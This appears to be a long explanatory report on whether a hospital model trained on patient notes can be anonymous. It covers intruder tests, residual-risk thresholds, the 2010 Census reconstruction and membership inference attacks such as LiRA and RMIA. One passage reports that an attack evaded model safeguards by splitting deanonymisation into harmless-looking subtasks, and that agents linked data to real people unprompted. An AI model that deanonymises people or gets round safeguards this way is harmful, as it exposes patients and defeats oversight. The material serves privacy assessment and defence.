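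Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked the agent to find the person on the web. It correctly named 226 of them (67 per cent), wrongly named 25 and mostly abstained on the rest, at $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues do not think the agent outperforms a skilled investigator, who would notice the same clues but might need hours to do what the agent does in minutes.

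People who publish their LinkedIn profile are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous, so the 67 per cent is likely to be too high for the average user. The researchers argue that the rate of wrong answers should still be low for ordinary users, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess more often about them.

Agents have also identified people whose identities a company had tried to protect. Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes an attack on 24 of these interviews that identified six scientists by matching their project descriptions to published papers. Lermen and colleagues identified nine out of 33, and two further identifications appeared to be wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the interviewees, so the researchers had to judge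 for themselves whether each match was right.

To get around this, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They knew who each interview was based on, and they blocked search results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people. Of 15 model configurations, the best five each identified between 47 and 48 per cent of the interviewees.

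The models' confidence was a much better guide to accuracy than the census intruders' confidence. For six configurations, between 18 and 45 per cent of all proposed names were right, compared with between 89 and 97 per cent of those proposed with high confidence. An attacker could therefore discard the doubtful claims and trust most of the others. Part of the difference from the census test must come from the data, because the ONS had swapped details between households and nobody had done this to the interviews. When Wen and Li replaced identifying details with plausible false ones, average accuracy halved, though several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Masking names of people, places and organisations protected the interviewees less, and at least one model still identified 85.3 per cent of a sample of interviews that models had identified before masking.

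Wen and Li also switched off web search for some of the models. Without it, three models with downloadable weights still named 15 to 28 per cent of the interviewees. They could only have done this from what they learned in training, so their weights contain enough about these people to link a description to a name. The result has limited bearing on the hospital's patients, because the interviewees all had public web pages and the man with Fabry disease may have none. An authority might also regard some of the facts as general knowledge.

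The hospital cannot rely on AI companies to make their models refuse. The attack in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* got past safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. Wen and Li found that privacy instructions cut accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent on the interviews they used to compare defences. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search. Someone who runs a downloaded model can also leave out such instructions.

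All these researchers gave the agents text about a person. An attacker who starts from the hospital's weights must first extract details about a patient from the model and then work out who the patient is. The experiments show that agents can do the second part cheaply. An agent that can program could probably help with the first part too, for instance by running published attack code, but none of these experiments tested that.

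### Whether anyone would try

The ICO's test assumes that the intruder wants to identify someone, so an organisation can't pass it by saying that nobody would try. In its wider assessment, the ICO also asks how likely it is that someone would want to identify people and how valuable the data would seem to them. It generally does not expect doctors and financial advisers to be motivated intruders, because their professions bind them to confidentiality, though an organisation should consider what might lead them to break the rules.

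The EDPB is more sceptical and warns against treating "lack of motivation" as a factor at all. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and people can identify someone by accident or because circumstances force them to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report something close to such an accident in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, where agents sometimes linked data to real people during ordinary tasks without being asked. They also tested agents on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. On the sparsest version of the data, the agents recovered 79.2 per cent of identities, compared with 56.0 per cent for a classical matching method.

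The EDPB lets an assessor consider what the identified data would be worth to an attacker, to the extent that this offsets the cost and effort, as well as the risks the attacker would run. This value differs from sensitivity, since a list of people's hobbies may be harmless but still valuable to an advertiser.

The EDPB's list of possible attackers is also wider than ICO's original definition. Besides the controller and those who receive the data, it includes:

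- rogue employees;
- partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours;
- investigative journalists;
- law enforcement and intelligence agencies, domestic and foreign;
- unethical companies and cybercriminals.

An assessor need not consider every kind of intruder in every case, but intruders may combine their abilities. The man's sister could supply facts about him to someone who knows how to attack a model. The hospital may doubt that a foreign intelligence agency would care about its 5,000 patients, but the EDPB distrusts such arguments about motivation. A test that uses only amateurs who know nothing about the patients therefore covers a small part of what European law requires for published weights.

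### An intruder test for the hospital's weights

The hospital could adapt the census exercise to its model. It would need intruders with different abilities: specialists who have attacked models before, generalists working with an AI agent, and people who know some of the patients. Some specialists should come from outside, since the hospital's own engineers may miss the same weaknesses during the test that they missed during training. The man with Fabry disease could take part himself or let his sister try.

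The intruders should get everything a downloader would have. This means the weights, the documentation, enough computing power to run the model and train it further, and any public model that the hospital started from. An intruder can give the public model and the hospital's model the same prompt to see what changed when the hospital added its case notes. Three and a half hours and £50 would be far too little, since a specialist might spend the first day getting the model to run. Several weeks and thousands of pounds would be closer to what a determined stranger could spend.

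Security requirements make this kind of test difficult to run. Until the hospital decides to publish, the intruders have to work in a secure research environment, where staff review anything that leaves. The ONS kept its tables and the internet on separate laptops, which Tudor and colleagues admit may have hindered the intruders. This separation would hinder an AI agent even more, because the agent works by comparing what it has found with web pages. If the agent types the man's diagnosis and admission date into a search engine, it also discloses them to the search company. The hospital could run a downloaded agent inside the environment and have a member of staff approve each search, but the attack would then be slower and weaker than one a real intruder could mount.

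Intruders who choose their own targets may find routes that nobody expected, but they will ignore most patients. The hospital should therefore also assign targets. Some should be chosen at random, and others because they seem especially exposed, such as patients with rare diseases, duplicated records or a story in the local press. The list should also include decoys, similar patients whose records the hospital holds but left out of the training data. If an intruder gives the right month of admission for 6 of 50 patients in the training data and 5 of 50 decoys, the intruder is probably guessing or using public sources. If the intruder is right about 6 of those patients and none of the decoys, the model is probably the source. The test only works if the intruders don't know who the decoys are.

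As in the census, each intruder should record the claim, the evidence and their confidence before anyone reveals the answer. The hospital can then check the claim in three steps:

1. Find the patient in the training data, in the form in which the model processed it.
2. Compare this with the original medical record. If the hospital shifted dates before training, the model might give 9 March for an admission on 3 March, and the intruder would be right about the training data but wrong about the patient.
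3. For a correct claim, make the with-and-without comparison by repeating the intruder's prompts on models trained without the patient's data.

The hospital needs the third step only for correct claims, so it might have to retrain only a few dozen times instead of thousands. If the intruder used an agent, the hospital should also check whether the agent can make the same claim without access to the hospital's model, since an agent's own training data sometimes includes information about the same people.

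The pass mark has to be stricter than for the census. The ONS was satisfied if most claims were wrong, but a single correct claim that the intruder had good reason to trust would show that the hospital's model is not anonymous. If nobody succeeds, the hospital could check whether the intruders were skilled enough by giving them a second model, trained on data that includes some invented patients, and counting how many of those patients they recover. The number of targets limits how low a risk the hospital can infer from a test without any successes.

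### What acquaintances notice

Software can test thousands of records overnight, but it detects only what its designers specified. An automated extraction test, for example, may search a model's output for passages that match the training text. Suppose the model, asked for a typical case of Fabry disease, describes a ferry engineer whose hands have burned since childhood and whose brother died while waiting for a kidney. If the discharge letter in the training data uses different wording, the software may find no match, even though the man's sister would recognise him.

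She might then ask the model what else had happened to the engineer and learn of a psychiatric admission he had never mentioned to her. In the census exercise, some intruders stopped once they had found someone, even though they had been encouraged in their briefing to look for new information. This second stage matters more for a hospital's model, so intruders should be told to keep asking.

Human testers also show where people will wrongly think they have identified someone. Some of the census intruders worried that small counts of certain ethnic and religious groups would expose people, but in every case the count they relied on was wrong, because they had misread the table or the ONS had swapped a record. A model can easily invent a patient who resembles a real one. If a real ferry engineer's colleagues read about a fictional ferry engineer with an addiction, they may believe it is him.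 An automated test would not detect this, because no training record matches the invented patient.

The hospital can run this part of the test only on a small scale. It cannot ask a patient's relatives to search for him without revealing that he was a patient, so it needs his consent. Patients who agree probably have less to hide from their families than those who refuse, so the test will provide the least evidence about the people whom recognition would harm most.

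## Agency thresholds for residual risk

A human intruder test takes weeks and covers one release. Agencies that publish thousands of tables need quicker checks, so they also use residual-risk thresholds, which are numerical limits that every release must meet, such as a minimum group size. The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada recommend a limit of 0.09 on the probability of re-identification in clinical data. Whether the hospital could use this limit to define an insignificant likelihood for model weights depends on where the number comes from and what it measures.

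### Minimum counts and minimum groups

If a hospital table shows that one man in his forties came in with kidney failure in March, anyone who knows of such a man can pick him out and read whatever else the table shows about him. If the table counts two such men, each can subtract himself and learn about the other. A minimum count below three per cell therefore makes little sense, and a larger minimum gives some protection against acquaintances who pool what they know.

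No calculation yields the right minimum group size. The most common minimum is 5, but some public health offices use 3, the US agency that runs Medicare uses 11, and some Canadian data holders use 20. More sensitive data doesn't reliably get a higher minimum, since US health agencies have recommended 3 for HIV statistics.

A minimum count also protects only one table at a time. If the hospital publishes that 12 men in their forties came in with kidney failure in March, and elsewhere that 11 of them had no rare disease, both counts satisfy a minimum of 11. But subtraction shows that exactly one of them had a rare disease.

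For files with one row per person, the equivalent rule is k-anonymity. A file is k-anonymous if every row shares its identifying values, such as age, sex and postcode, with at least k − 1 other rows. An attacker who knows these values for the man with Fabry disease, and knows that he is in the file, can narrow the search to k rows but must then guess:

probability of picking the right row = 1 / k

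If only one row matches, the attacker is certain. If the hospital replaces the man's exact age with "40 to 49" and his diagnosis with "metabolic disorder", and 14 rows then match, the probability of picking the right row falls to about 0.07. The Sentinel Initiative's *Toolkit for Assessing and Mitigating Risk of Re-Identification* has data holders begin with the smallest group of matching rows, because they usually cannot inspect the outside data that an attacker would use.

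The answer depends on which facts the hospital expects attackers to know. The European Medicines Agency (2016) counts a variable as identifying if its value is stable over time, differs between people and is something an attacker could find out. The man's sister knows he went into hospital on 3 March. If the file includes admission dates and the hospital left them out of its calculation, she can narrow the 14 rows to one.

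Large groups don't prevent inference, either. If all 14 men have had psychiatric treatment, an attacker learns this about his target without knowing which row is the target's. Stricter rules called l-diversity and t-closeness address this, but the European Medicines Agency is reluctant to recommend them because researchers need to draw inferences from clinical data. Its threshold therefore doesn't cover inference, the risk that matters most for weights.

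### Where 0.09 comes from

The European Medicines Agency publishes the clinical reports that companies submit for medicine approval. Companies must anonymise the reports first, and the agency advises them to keep the probability of re-identification no higher than 0.09 for the record most at risk. It took this number from a US Institute of Medicine report and from precedents for publishing health data. Medicare's minimum count of 11 matches the limit, since 1/11 is about 0.09. The agency thus adopted a convention from earlier releases rather than deriving the limit from the harm a patient might suffer.

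Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* recommends the same limit, 0.09, and equates it with a group of 11. Because 1/11 is 0.0909, a company that took the limit literally would need a group of 12. Canada's Federal Court asks whether there is a "serious possibility" of identifying someone, whereas European law requires the chance to be insignificant. It is easier to argue that a chance of one in eleven is not a serious possibility than that it is insignificant.

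Neither regulator treats the number as binding. The European Medicines Agency's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), which also cover Canadian releases, encourage a maximum of 0.09, and the agency's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025) lists no change to it. Companies may choose another threshold if they justify it, and many have not calculated the risk. In the agency's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070*, 26 of 29 products had a qualitative assessment, with ratings such as "low" or "very low", and two had a quantitative one.

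The calculated risk also depends on the population used to calculate it. Health Canada lets a company count the patients in one trial, in all similar trials or in a whole region. A woman who is the only participant of her age in a trial has a risk of 1, but if 200 similar women took part in comparable trials, the company could argue for 1/200. This is reasonable when outsiders cannot know which trial she joined. The hospital could not argue this for the man with Fabry disease, because his neighbours know where he was treated.

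Ontario's privacy regulator varies the threshold with the potential invasion of privacy. The 2016 edition of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *De-identification Guidelines for Structured Data* gives 0.1 for a low invasion, 0.075 for a medium one and 0.05 for a high one. (A much longer edition replaced it in October 2025, according to IAPP's *Ontario's IPC updates internationally renowned de-identification guidelines*.) The regulator also considers how likely an attack is:

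overall risk = probability that someone attacks × probability that the attack succeeds

Suppose an attack on a hospital's file would succeed with probability 0.3. If the hospital shares the file with one well-run institute, where the probability of an attack is 0.2, the overall risk is 0.06. If it publishes the file, the regulator tells it to assume an attack, so the overall risk is 0.3. The hospital would also have to assume an attack if it published model weights, so the overall risk would be the probability that the attack succeeds.

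### Averages and the worst case

A threshold means little until the agency has decided whose risk to compare with it. Take a file on 10,000 people, of whom 9,990 have a re-identification risk of 0.001 and ten have a risk of 0.9. The average is:

(9,990 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.9) / 10,000 = 18.99 / 10,000 ≈ 0.002

| Rule | Figure to check | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.002 | 0.09 | Pass |
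| Strict average | Highest risk is 0.9 | Nobody above 0.33, then average below 0.09 | Fail |
| Maximum risk | Highest risk is 0.9 | 0.09 | Fail |

The average risk meets the threshold because 9,990 people are at low risk, but that does not protect the other ten. An attacker who targeted everyone would expect to identify about 19 people, including nine of those ten. An attacker who wanted to embarrass the hospital would target only the ten. The European Medicines Agency and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario therefore use the maximum risk, not the average, for public releases. The EDPB's rule that the risk must be insignificant for every person also requires using the maximum.

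Ontario allows a strict average, which includes a cap on individual risk, for releases to a few known recipients, on the assumption that they have no reason to pick out the most vulnerable rows. The cap matters because the average can be low even when some people are easy to identify. Under k-anonymity, each person in a group of k has a risk of 1/k, so every group adds 1 to the total, and the average risk is the number of groups divided by the number of rows. If 5,000 patients fall into 250 groups, the average is 0.05 even if 100 of the groups contain a single patient, whom an attacker could identify with certainty.

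### Degrees of freedom

A regression has no cells, so agencies check its degrees of freedom, which are the number of records minus the number of parameters estimated from them. This rule is more relevant to model weights. In 2010 Brandt and colleagues set a minimum of ten in guidelines for European statisticians who check research outputs. By this rule, the hospital could publish the blood-pressure line fitted to 5,000 patients, which has 4,998 degrees of freedom, but not the one fitted to two, which has none.

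But the rule can fail when one parameter depends on one person. Suppose the hospital publishes a regression that predicts length of stay from age and from whether the patient has Fabry disease. It has three parameters (a starting value, an effect of age and an adjustment for Fabry disease), which leaves 4,997 degrees of freedom. If only one patient has the disease, the fitted adjustment will make the prediction for him exactly right. Anyone who knows his age can then calculate his length of stay to the day.

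### The 2010 Census reconstruction

The US Census Bureau's experiment on its own tables showed how much an attacker can learn from many outputs together. The 2010 Census produced more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables, most of them for individual census blocks, the smallest areas, some of which have one resident. Attackers can combine such tables like clues in a puzzle. Suppose a block has three residents, and the tables show that:

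- two are women and one is a man;
- one is aged 30 to 34 and two are aged 60 to 64;
- one woman is aged 60 to 64.

The other woman must then be 30 to 34, and the man 60 to 64. The attacker uses further tables to add race and ethnicity in the same way, until they have reconstructed a row for each resident. To re-identify residents, the attacker needs another file with names, addresses, ages and sexes. If that file lists only one man in his early sixties on the block, the attacker can attach his name to the row and learn his race and ethnicity.

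In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Census Bureau researchers used 34 of the 180 table sets to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from published data alone that every reconstructed record was correct. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) reports the Bureau's estimate that an attacker with an accurate file of names could re-identify 179 million people, about 58 per cent of the population.

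The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the Bureau had not worked out how many matches would occur by chance. They compared this to a clinical trial without a control group, and concluded from a simulation that chance would produce most of the reported matches. A calculation shows why this is plausible. Take a block of 100 people and an invented row for a woman of 34. If each resident has a 1 in 160 chance of being a woman of that age, the probability that at least one resident matches the row is:

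1 − (1 − 1/160)^100 ≈ 0.47

Nearly half of such invented rows would count as matches, even though whoever invented them knew nothing about the block. Having to guess race as well can make a match only slightly harder. If 95 of the 100 residents are white, someone who guesses "white" every time is right for 95 of them without using any census tables.

Bureau researchers replied by testing the attack on people for whom this kind of guess fails. Within the blocks they had reconstructed perfectly, they looked at residents who were unique in age and sex and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on the block. The attack inferred the race and ethnicity of these 3.4 million people with 95 per cent accuracy, whereas always guessing the most common answer would be wrong for all of them. This is a good answer to the objection about chance, but it concerns only about 1 per cent of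 the population and doesn't justify using the 58 per cent figure to measure what the tables revealed.

Muralidhar also objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, and that each would attach different identities to the rows. The later finding about verified blocks resolves this for 97 million people, but not for the other two-thirds of the population, who tend to live in larger blocks. Even a critical paper, *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), accepts that simple arithmetic can reconstruct most blocks if ages are grouped, but it argues that the attack can only recover data the Bureau had already protected by altering the records before compiling the tables. That protection depends on how many records the Bureau altered, since an attacker would be right about most people if the Bureau left most records unchanged. For the 2020 Census, the Bureau switched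 to differential privacy, which provably limits how much one person's data can change the published results.

Anyone who tests a model can make the mistake that Ruggles and Van Riper described. A tester who asks the hospital's model for patients' sex will be right about half the time even if the model has memorised nothing, and that is far above the 0.09 limit. A tester who guessed the exact date of admission would be right 0.3 per cent of the time. If the model raises this to 5 per cent, the attacker is about 18 times more likely to be right, but the result is still within the limit. A fixed probability makes sense for picking a row out of k identical ones, but the success of an inference has to be compared with guessing without the model. The EDPB's with-and-without comparison provides that baseline.

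The baseline also has to be specific to the person. On the block with 95 white residents, an attack that gets everyone's race right is only five percentage points more accurate on average than guessing that everyone is white. But for the other five residents, it raises the attacker's accuracy from zero to 100 per cent.

### What could replace a cell in a model

A table cell of 11 people protects each person in it because an attacker who knows only the published variables cannot tell them apart from the other ten. The agency can also count the people in a cell before publishing it. Model weights have no comparable count, and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a guidance page for people who check research outputs, treats models as a different kind of risk from other outputs. An agency would have to base a threshold for weights on the training data, the size of the model or the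 results of attacks.

The number of times a passage occurs in the training data looks most like a cell count, but it can count copies of one person's record rather than different people. If 300 patients' letters contain the words "admitted with kidney failure", a model that repeats them exposes nobody. But if the hospital removed only passages that occur fewer than 11 times, it would keep one patient's discharge letter that is in the data 11 times because the hospital sent it to 11 clinics. Models tend to memorise such duplicated records first.

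Counting patients instead of copies would fix this, but a combination of facts could still single out one patient. Admission on 3 March, kidney failure and a job on the ferries may each apply to more than 11 patients, while only one patient fits all three. A model can connect facts from different parts of a letter, so the hospital would have to check combinations too. Almost every letter is unique if enough details are considered, and removing everything unique would leave little to train on.

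Another candidate is the number of records per parameter, which extends the degrees-of-freedom rule to large models. With 5,000 records and one billion weights, the hospital's model would have about minus one billion degrees of freedom. Counting every word in every summary as a separate observation would add only a few million, so the result would still be negative. A minimum of ten would therefore rule out this model however carefully the hospital trained it, even though a model with the capacity to memorise patient records may not have done so.

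The hospital could improve the ratio by freezing most of the weights and training only one million of them. At 3.6 bits per weight, those weights could still hold the equivalent of 225 patient summaries. The ratio does not show which patients those would be, and it is the same for the man with Fabry disease as for a patient with a broken wrist. It is therefore useful mainly as a warning sign, which is how CNIL treats it.

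The success of an attack on each patient's record is the closest measure to 1/k, because it gives every person a separate figure and can show who is worst protected. It also applies to text, images and laboratory values. To use it, the hospital would have to convert the attack's overall error rates into a probability for one record, which requires further assumptions about what the attacker already knows.

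Unlike the size of a cell, an attack's success depends on the attacker. If today's best attack has a 2 per cent chance of recovering the man's admission date and a researcher finds one next year with a 40 per cent chance, his risk has changed although the file hasn't. Testing therefore gives only a minimum for the risk, but an agency needs a maximum to compare with its threshold. The percentage is also an average across models, and the hospital publishes only one. If testers train 100 models on the same patients and an attack recovers the date from two of them, the success rate is 2 per cent, but an attacker will get the date if the hospital publishes one of those two.

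### Probability against effort

A single limit such as 0.09 also does not account for the effort an attack takes. This matters little for a table, since finding the matching rows takes minutes. But an attack on model weights can take anything from one prompt to months of expert work, and European law makes cost and time part of the definition of identifiability.

In *A Quantitative Approach to the GDPR's Anonymization and Pseudonymization Tests* (2025), Holzenberger and Maxwell use methods from law and economics to propose charts that plot the effort of an attack against the probability of re-identification. They use these charts to apply the GDPR's anonymity test to a large language model. They separately consider whether an organisation appropriately protects personal data that it has not anonymised, using a differentially private database as the example.

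For the hospital's model, such a chart might show that an attacker who spends €100 has a 0.1 per cent chance of recovering the man's admission date, one who spends €5,000 has a 4 per cent chance, and one who spends €500,000 has a 60 per cent chance. With a limit of 0.09, or 9 per cent, the model passes against the first two attackers and fails against the third. The hospital and the regulator could then argue about whether anyone is reasonably likely to spend €500,000, which is a more precise question than whether the weights are "really" anonymous. Holzenberger and Maxwell offer their graphs to help people discuss and decide whether data pass the test, but somebody still has to choose the acceptable probability and the plausible budget.

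The hospital would also need a separate curve for its worst-protected patients, since a curve for the average patient would repeat the mistake of average-risk rules. The cost per patient may also be much lower than the total cost of the attack. Someone who spends €5,000 developing an attack can run it against all 5,000 patients for €1 each, plus computing time. If the attacker then publishes the code, the next person pays almost nothing for development, so the curve the hospital drew before release may have been right only for the first attacker.

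## Membership inference experiments

A threshold for weights would need a separate figure for each patient, which researchers most often get from membership inference. The attacker already has a record, such as the Fabry patient's discharge letter, and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Published success rates range from near certainty to little better than chance, depending largely on which records the researchers compared, how well they had trained the model and how they counted mistakes.

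### Comparing the loss with and without a record

In the simplest attack, the attacker runs the record through the model and guesses that it was in the training data if the loss is below a fixed cut-off. This produces errors because some records are easier to predict than others. A routine letter about a broken wrist has a low loss in almost any medical model, while the Fabry patient's letter may have a high loss even in a model trained on it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that setting the cut-off separately for each record makes the attack much stronger.

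The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, does this with reference models, which imitate the model under attack. Against the hospital's model, it would work like this:

1. Collect a pool of similar patient records, including the man's.
2. Train many reference models, each on a random half of the pool, so that about half of them learn from his record.
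3. Measure the loss on his record in every reference model, and fit one bell curve to the results from models trained with it and another to the rest.
4. Measure the loss on his record in the hospital's model, and compare the heights of the two curves at that value:

likelihood ratio = height of the "with" curve / height of the "without" curve

Suppose the loss averages 1.8 in models trained with his record and 2.1 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the hospital's model has a loss of 1.85, the ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence that his record was in the training data. If the loss is 2.05, the ratio is about 1/20. Attackers often replace the loss with a rescaled measure of the model's confidence, whose distribution is closer to a bell curve.

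*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) justifies using a ratio by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that no other test catches more training records at the same false positive rate. The lemma assumes the attacker knows the true curves, but LiRA can only estimate them.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained 256 models on random halves of their data, so that each record was used to train exactly 128 of them. With this design, the hospital could use the same 256 models to compare training with and without each of its 5,000 patients, instead of retraining separately for each one. However, each reference model would be trained on only half the patients and may memorise them more than the published model does.

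Individual results would also help after release. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that finds no significant leakage across its training records and later receives an erasure request from one person. The overall result is only weak evidence about whether the model leaks that person's data, and if the company has deleted the training data, it can't repeat the comparison.

An outsider who wants to attack a new record with LiRA has to train new models that include it. An "offline" version takes less computation but is weaker. It uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the target model's loss on the record is unusually low by comparison. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) tried both versions on an image classifier with *PrivacyGuard*, Meta's software for privacy tests, using seven reference models. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that an attack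 gives a random training record a higher score than a random record from outside the training data. The full version reached an AUC of 0.61 and the offline version 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), published in 2024, is also designed to need fewer reference models. The attacker divides the probability that the hospital's model gives to the man's record by the average probability from the reference models, then calculates the same ratio for many other people's records. The man's score is the share of these people whose ratios are lower than his by a chosen margin, so if 9,950 out of 10,000 are, his score is 0.995. But with only 10,000 people to compare him with, the attacker cannot measure false positive rates much below 1 in 10,000.

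*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) compared RMIA and LiRA on a language model with 140 million weights. RMIA did better with four reference models (an AUC of 0.64 against 0.59), but LiRA did better with 64 (0.68 against 0.66). A hospital that wants to know the worst case should therefore use LiRA with many reference models, although an outsider with a small budget might choose RMIA.

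### Why researchers count false positives

Early attacks identified many training records but also wrongly flagged many others. Reza Shokri and colleagues published a pioneering attack on neural networks in 2017. According to figures compiled by Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, it identified 86 per cent of the training records in a dataset of Texas patients, but wrongly flagged about 39 per cent of the records not used in training. Its best result, with 97 per cent of flags correct, was against an image classifier that recognised only 20 per cent of new images. A simpler attack from 2018 flagged 99 per cent of the training images in a set of handwritten digits, but also 97 per cent of the images not used in training.

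Carlini and colleagues objected that average accuracy doesn't show whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. They proposed reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent or lower, where their own attack, LiRA, was ten times as powerful as earlier ones. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) had already shown that a broad measure can mislead. It tuned one attack for the widest gap between true and false positive rates. The gap reached 25 percentage points, but in a pool split evenly between training records and other records, only 58 per cent of those the attack flagged were training records. A variant tuned for few false positives had a gap of about one point, and 93 per cent of the records it flagged were training records.

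The AUC can mislead in the same way. When Jebreel and Sánchez attacked an image classifier, a fixed cut-off had a higher AUC than offline LiRA (0.60 against 0.56). But at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the cut-off identified only 0.1 per cent of the training images, no better than random flagging, while offline LiRA identified 3.3 per cent. This matters for anonymity because one exposed patient is enough to make the hospital's weights personal data. An attack that exposes 1 per cent of patients and fails for the rest may have a lower AUC than one that does slightly better than chance for everybody but exposes nobody.

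Training methods that limit overfitting reduce the risk. Jebreel and Sánchez applied standard ones, such as varying the training images and randomly switching off parts of the network. At the same false positive rate, the share of training images that full LiRA caught fell from 10.3 to 2.7 per cent, while accuracy on new images rose from 93.6 to 94.1 per cent. When they also started from a network already trained on other images, the share caught fell to 0.5 per cent and accuracy rose to 97.0 per cent. The hospital could use similar methods, but at 0.5 per cent the attack would still catch about 25 of its 5,000 patients.

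### Comparing texts from different years

Most developers of language models don't publish their training data, and training reference models of the same size is expensive. Many researchers therefore took the shortcut of treating texts from before a model's training cut-off as members (records in the training data) and texts published later as non-members. Attacks evaluated this way reached an AUC of about 0.8, according to Hayes and colleagues.

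When the training texts and the comparison texts come from different years, an attack can separate them by topic or date without detecting any memorisation, because later texts mention new people, products and events. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr demonstrated the problem in 2024 with "blind baselines", classifiers that read the texts but have no access to the model. These beat the reported attacks on several published benchmarks, as Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the model leaks its training data.

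The hospital could easily make the same mistake by training on patients admitted up to December and testing against patients admitted from January. If it introduced a new letter template at New Year, a program that recognises the template would separate the two groups perfectly. The hospital can avoid this by choosing the non-members at random from the same pool of patients before training starts.

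The hospital should also run the attack on a model that was trained on neither the training records nor the held-out records. It could use the public model that it started from. Banaei and colleagues ran this check when they compared papers they had added to the training data, whose text came from LaTeX source files, with held-out papers, whose text came from PDFs. On a model trained on neither group, the attack told them apart with an AUC of 0.84, so it was detecting the difference in format. When they put both groups in the same format, the AUC fell to about 0.48.

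Even with a well-chosen test, it may be unclear which texts count as members of the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with one inside it, and that a paraphrase can keep sensitive information without matching the original. If the man's family doctor summarised his discharge letter, a membership test on the summary might find no sign of membership even though the hospital's model had memorised what the letter said about him.

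### Strong attacks on language models

The failure of the early benchmarks left open whether language models leak little about membership or researchers had used weak attacks. To test this, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on up to 50 million web texts per model. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target.

When each target model was trained on its texts only once, with the amount of data usually recommended for its size, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. The largest model was among the least exposed, with an AUC of 0.55. In a pool of half members and half non-members, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for the 140-million-weight model were members. Chance would give about 500, so the attack works, but more than a quarter of these top-scoring texts were not members.

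Training repeatedly on the same data made the models more vulnerable. For the 140-million-weight model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after the first pass through the data to 0.80 after the tenth. With a fixed amount of data, larger models were also easier to attack. A hospital that trains a billion-weight model on a few thousand case notes, probably several times over, should therefore expect more leakage than Hayes and colleagues found in ordinary training on web text.

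Banaei and colleagues in effect ran the EDPB's with-and-without comparison on a language model that people use. The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data for its one-billion-weight model OLMo 2 1B, and the order of the data can be reconstructed. The researchers repeated a late stage of its training, which covers 50 billion tokens, with the same data in the same order except for a few substitutions. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The institute's own model served as the version trained without the inserted documents.

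Inserting a document once left a clear trace on average across 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before. In 85 per cent of pairs, the inserted document became more probable relative to the institute's model than its partner did. But the effect varied so much between documents that it rarely identified an individual inserted document. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the attack detected 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents, or 8.8 per cent after an adjustment for random variation within each document. Attacks without a reference model never detected more than 1.6 per cent.

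Part of the difficulty was that documents in neither model's training data also became more probable. Training on other scientific papers raised the probability of left-out papers more than training on an inserted paper raised that paper's probability. The hospital's model will likewise get better at predicting kidney patients in general, including those treated elsewhere. An attacker who compares it with the original public model could mistake this improvement for evidence that a particular patient was in the training data.

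With a separate cut-off for each type of text, the attack detected 52 per cent of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. Hospital case notes are often short and formulaic too, so the overall rate of 3.8 per cent may be too low an estimate for them.

However, no real attacker has an exact copy of the model trained without the documents. With separate cut-offs, the average detection rate was 16.5 per cent using the exact copy, 8.2 per cent using a model retrained on the same data in a different order, and 2.8 per cent using the public version from before the final stage. Someone who attacks the hospital's model will usually have the public model it started from, but not the other patients' records needed to train a better reference.

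A patient is much easier to detect when the training data contains several documents about them or copies of the same one. Scientific papers inserted once, twice, four times and eight times had detection rates of 6, 14, 41 and 79 per cent. These figures are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. The discharge letter that went to 11 clinics would be at high risk of detection.

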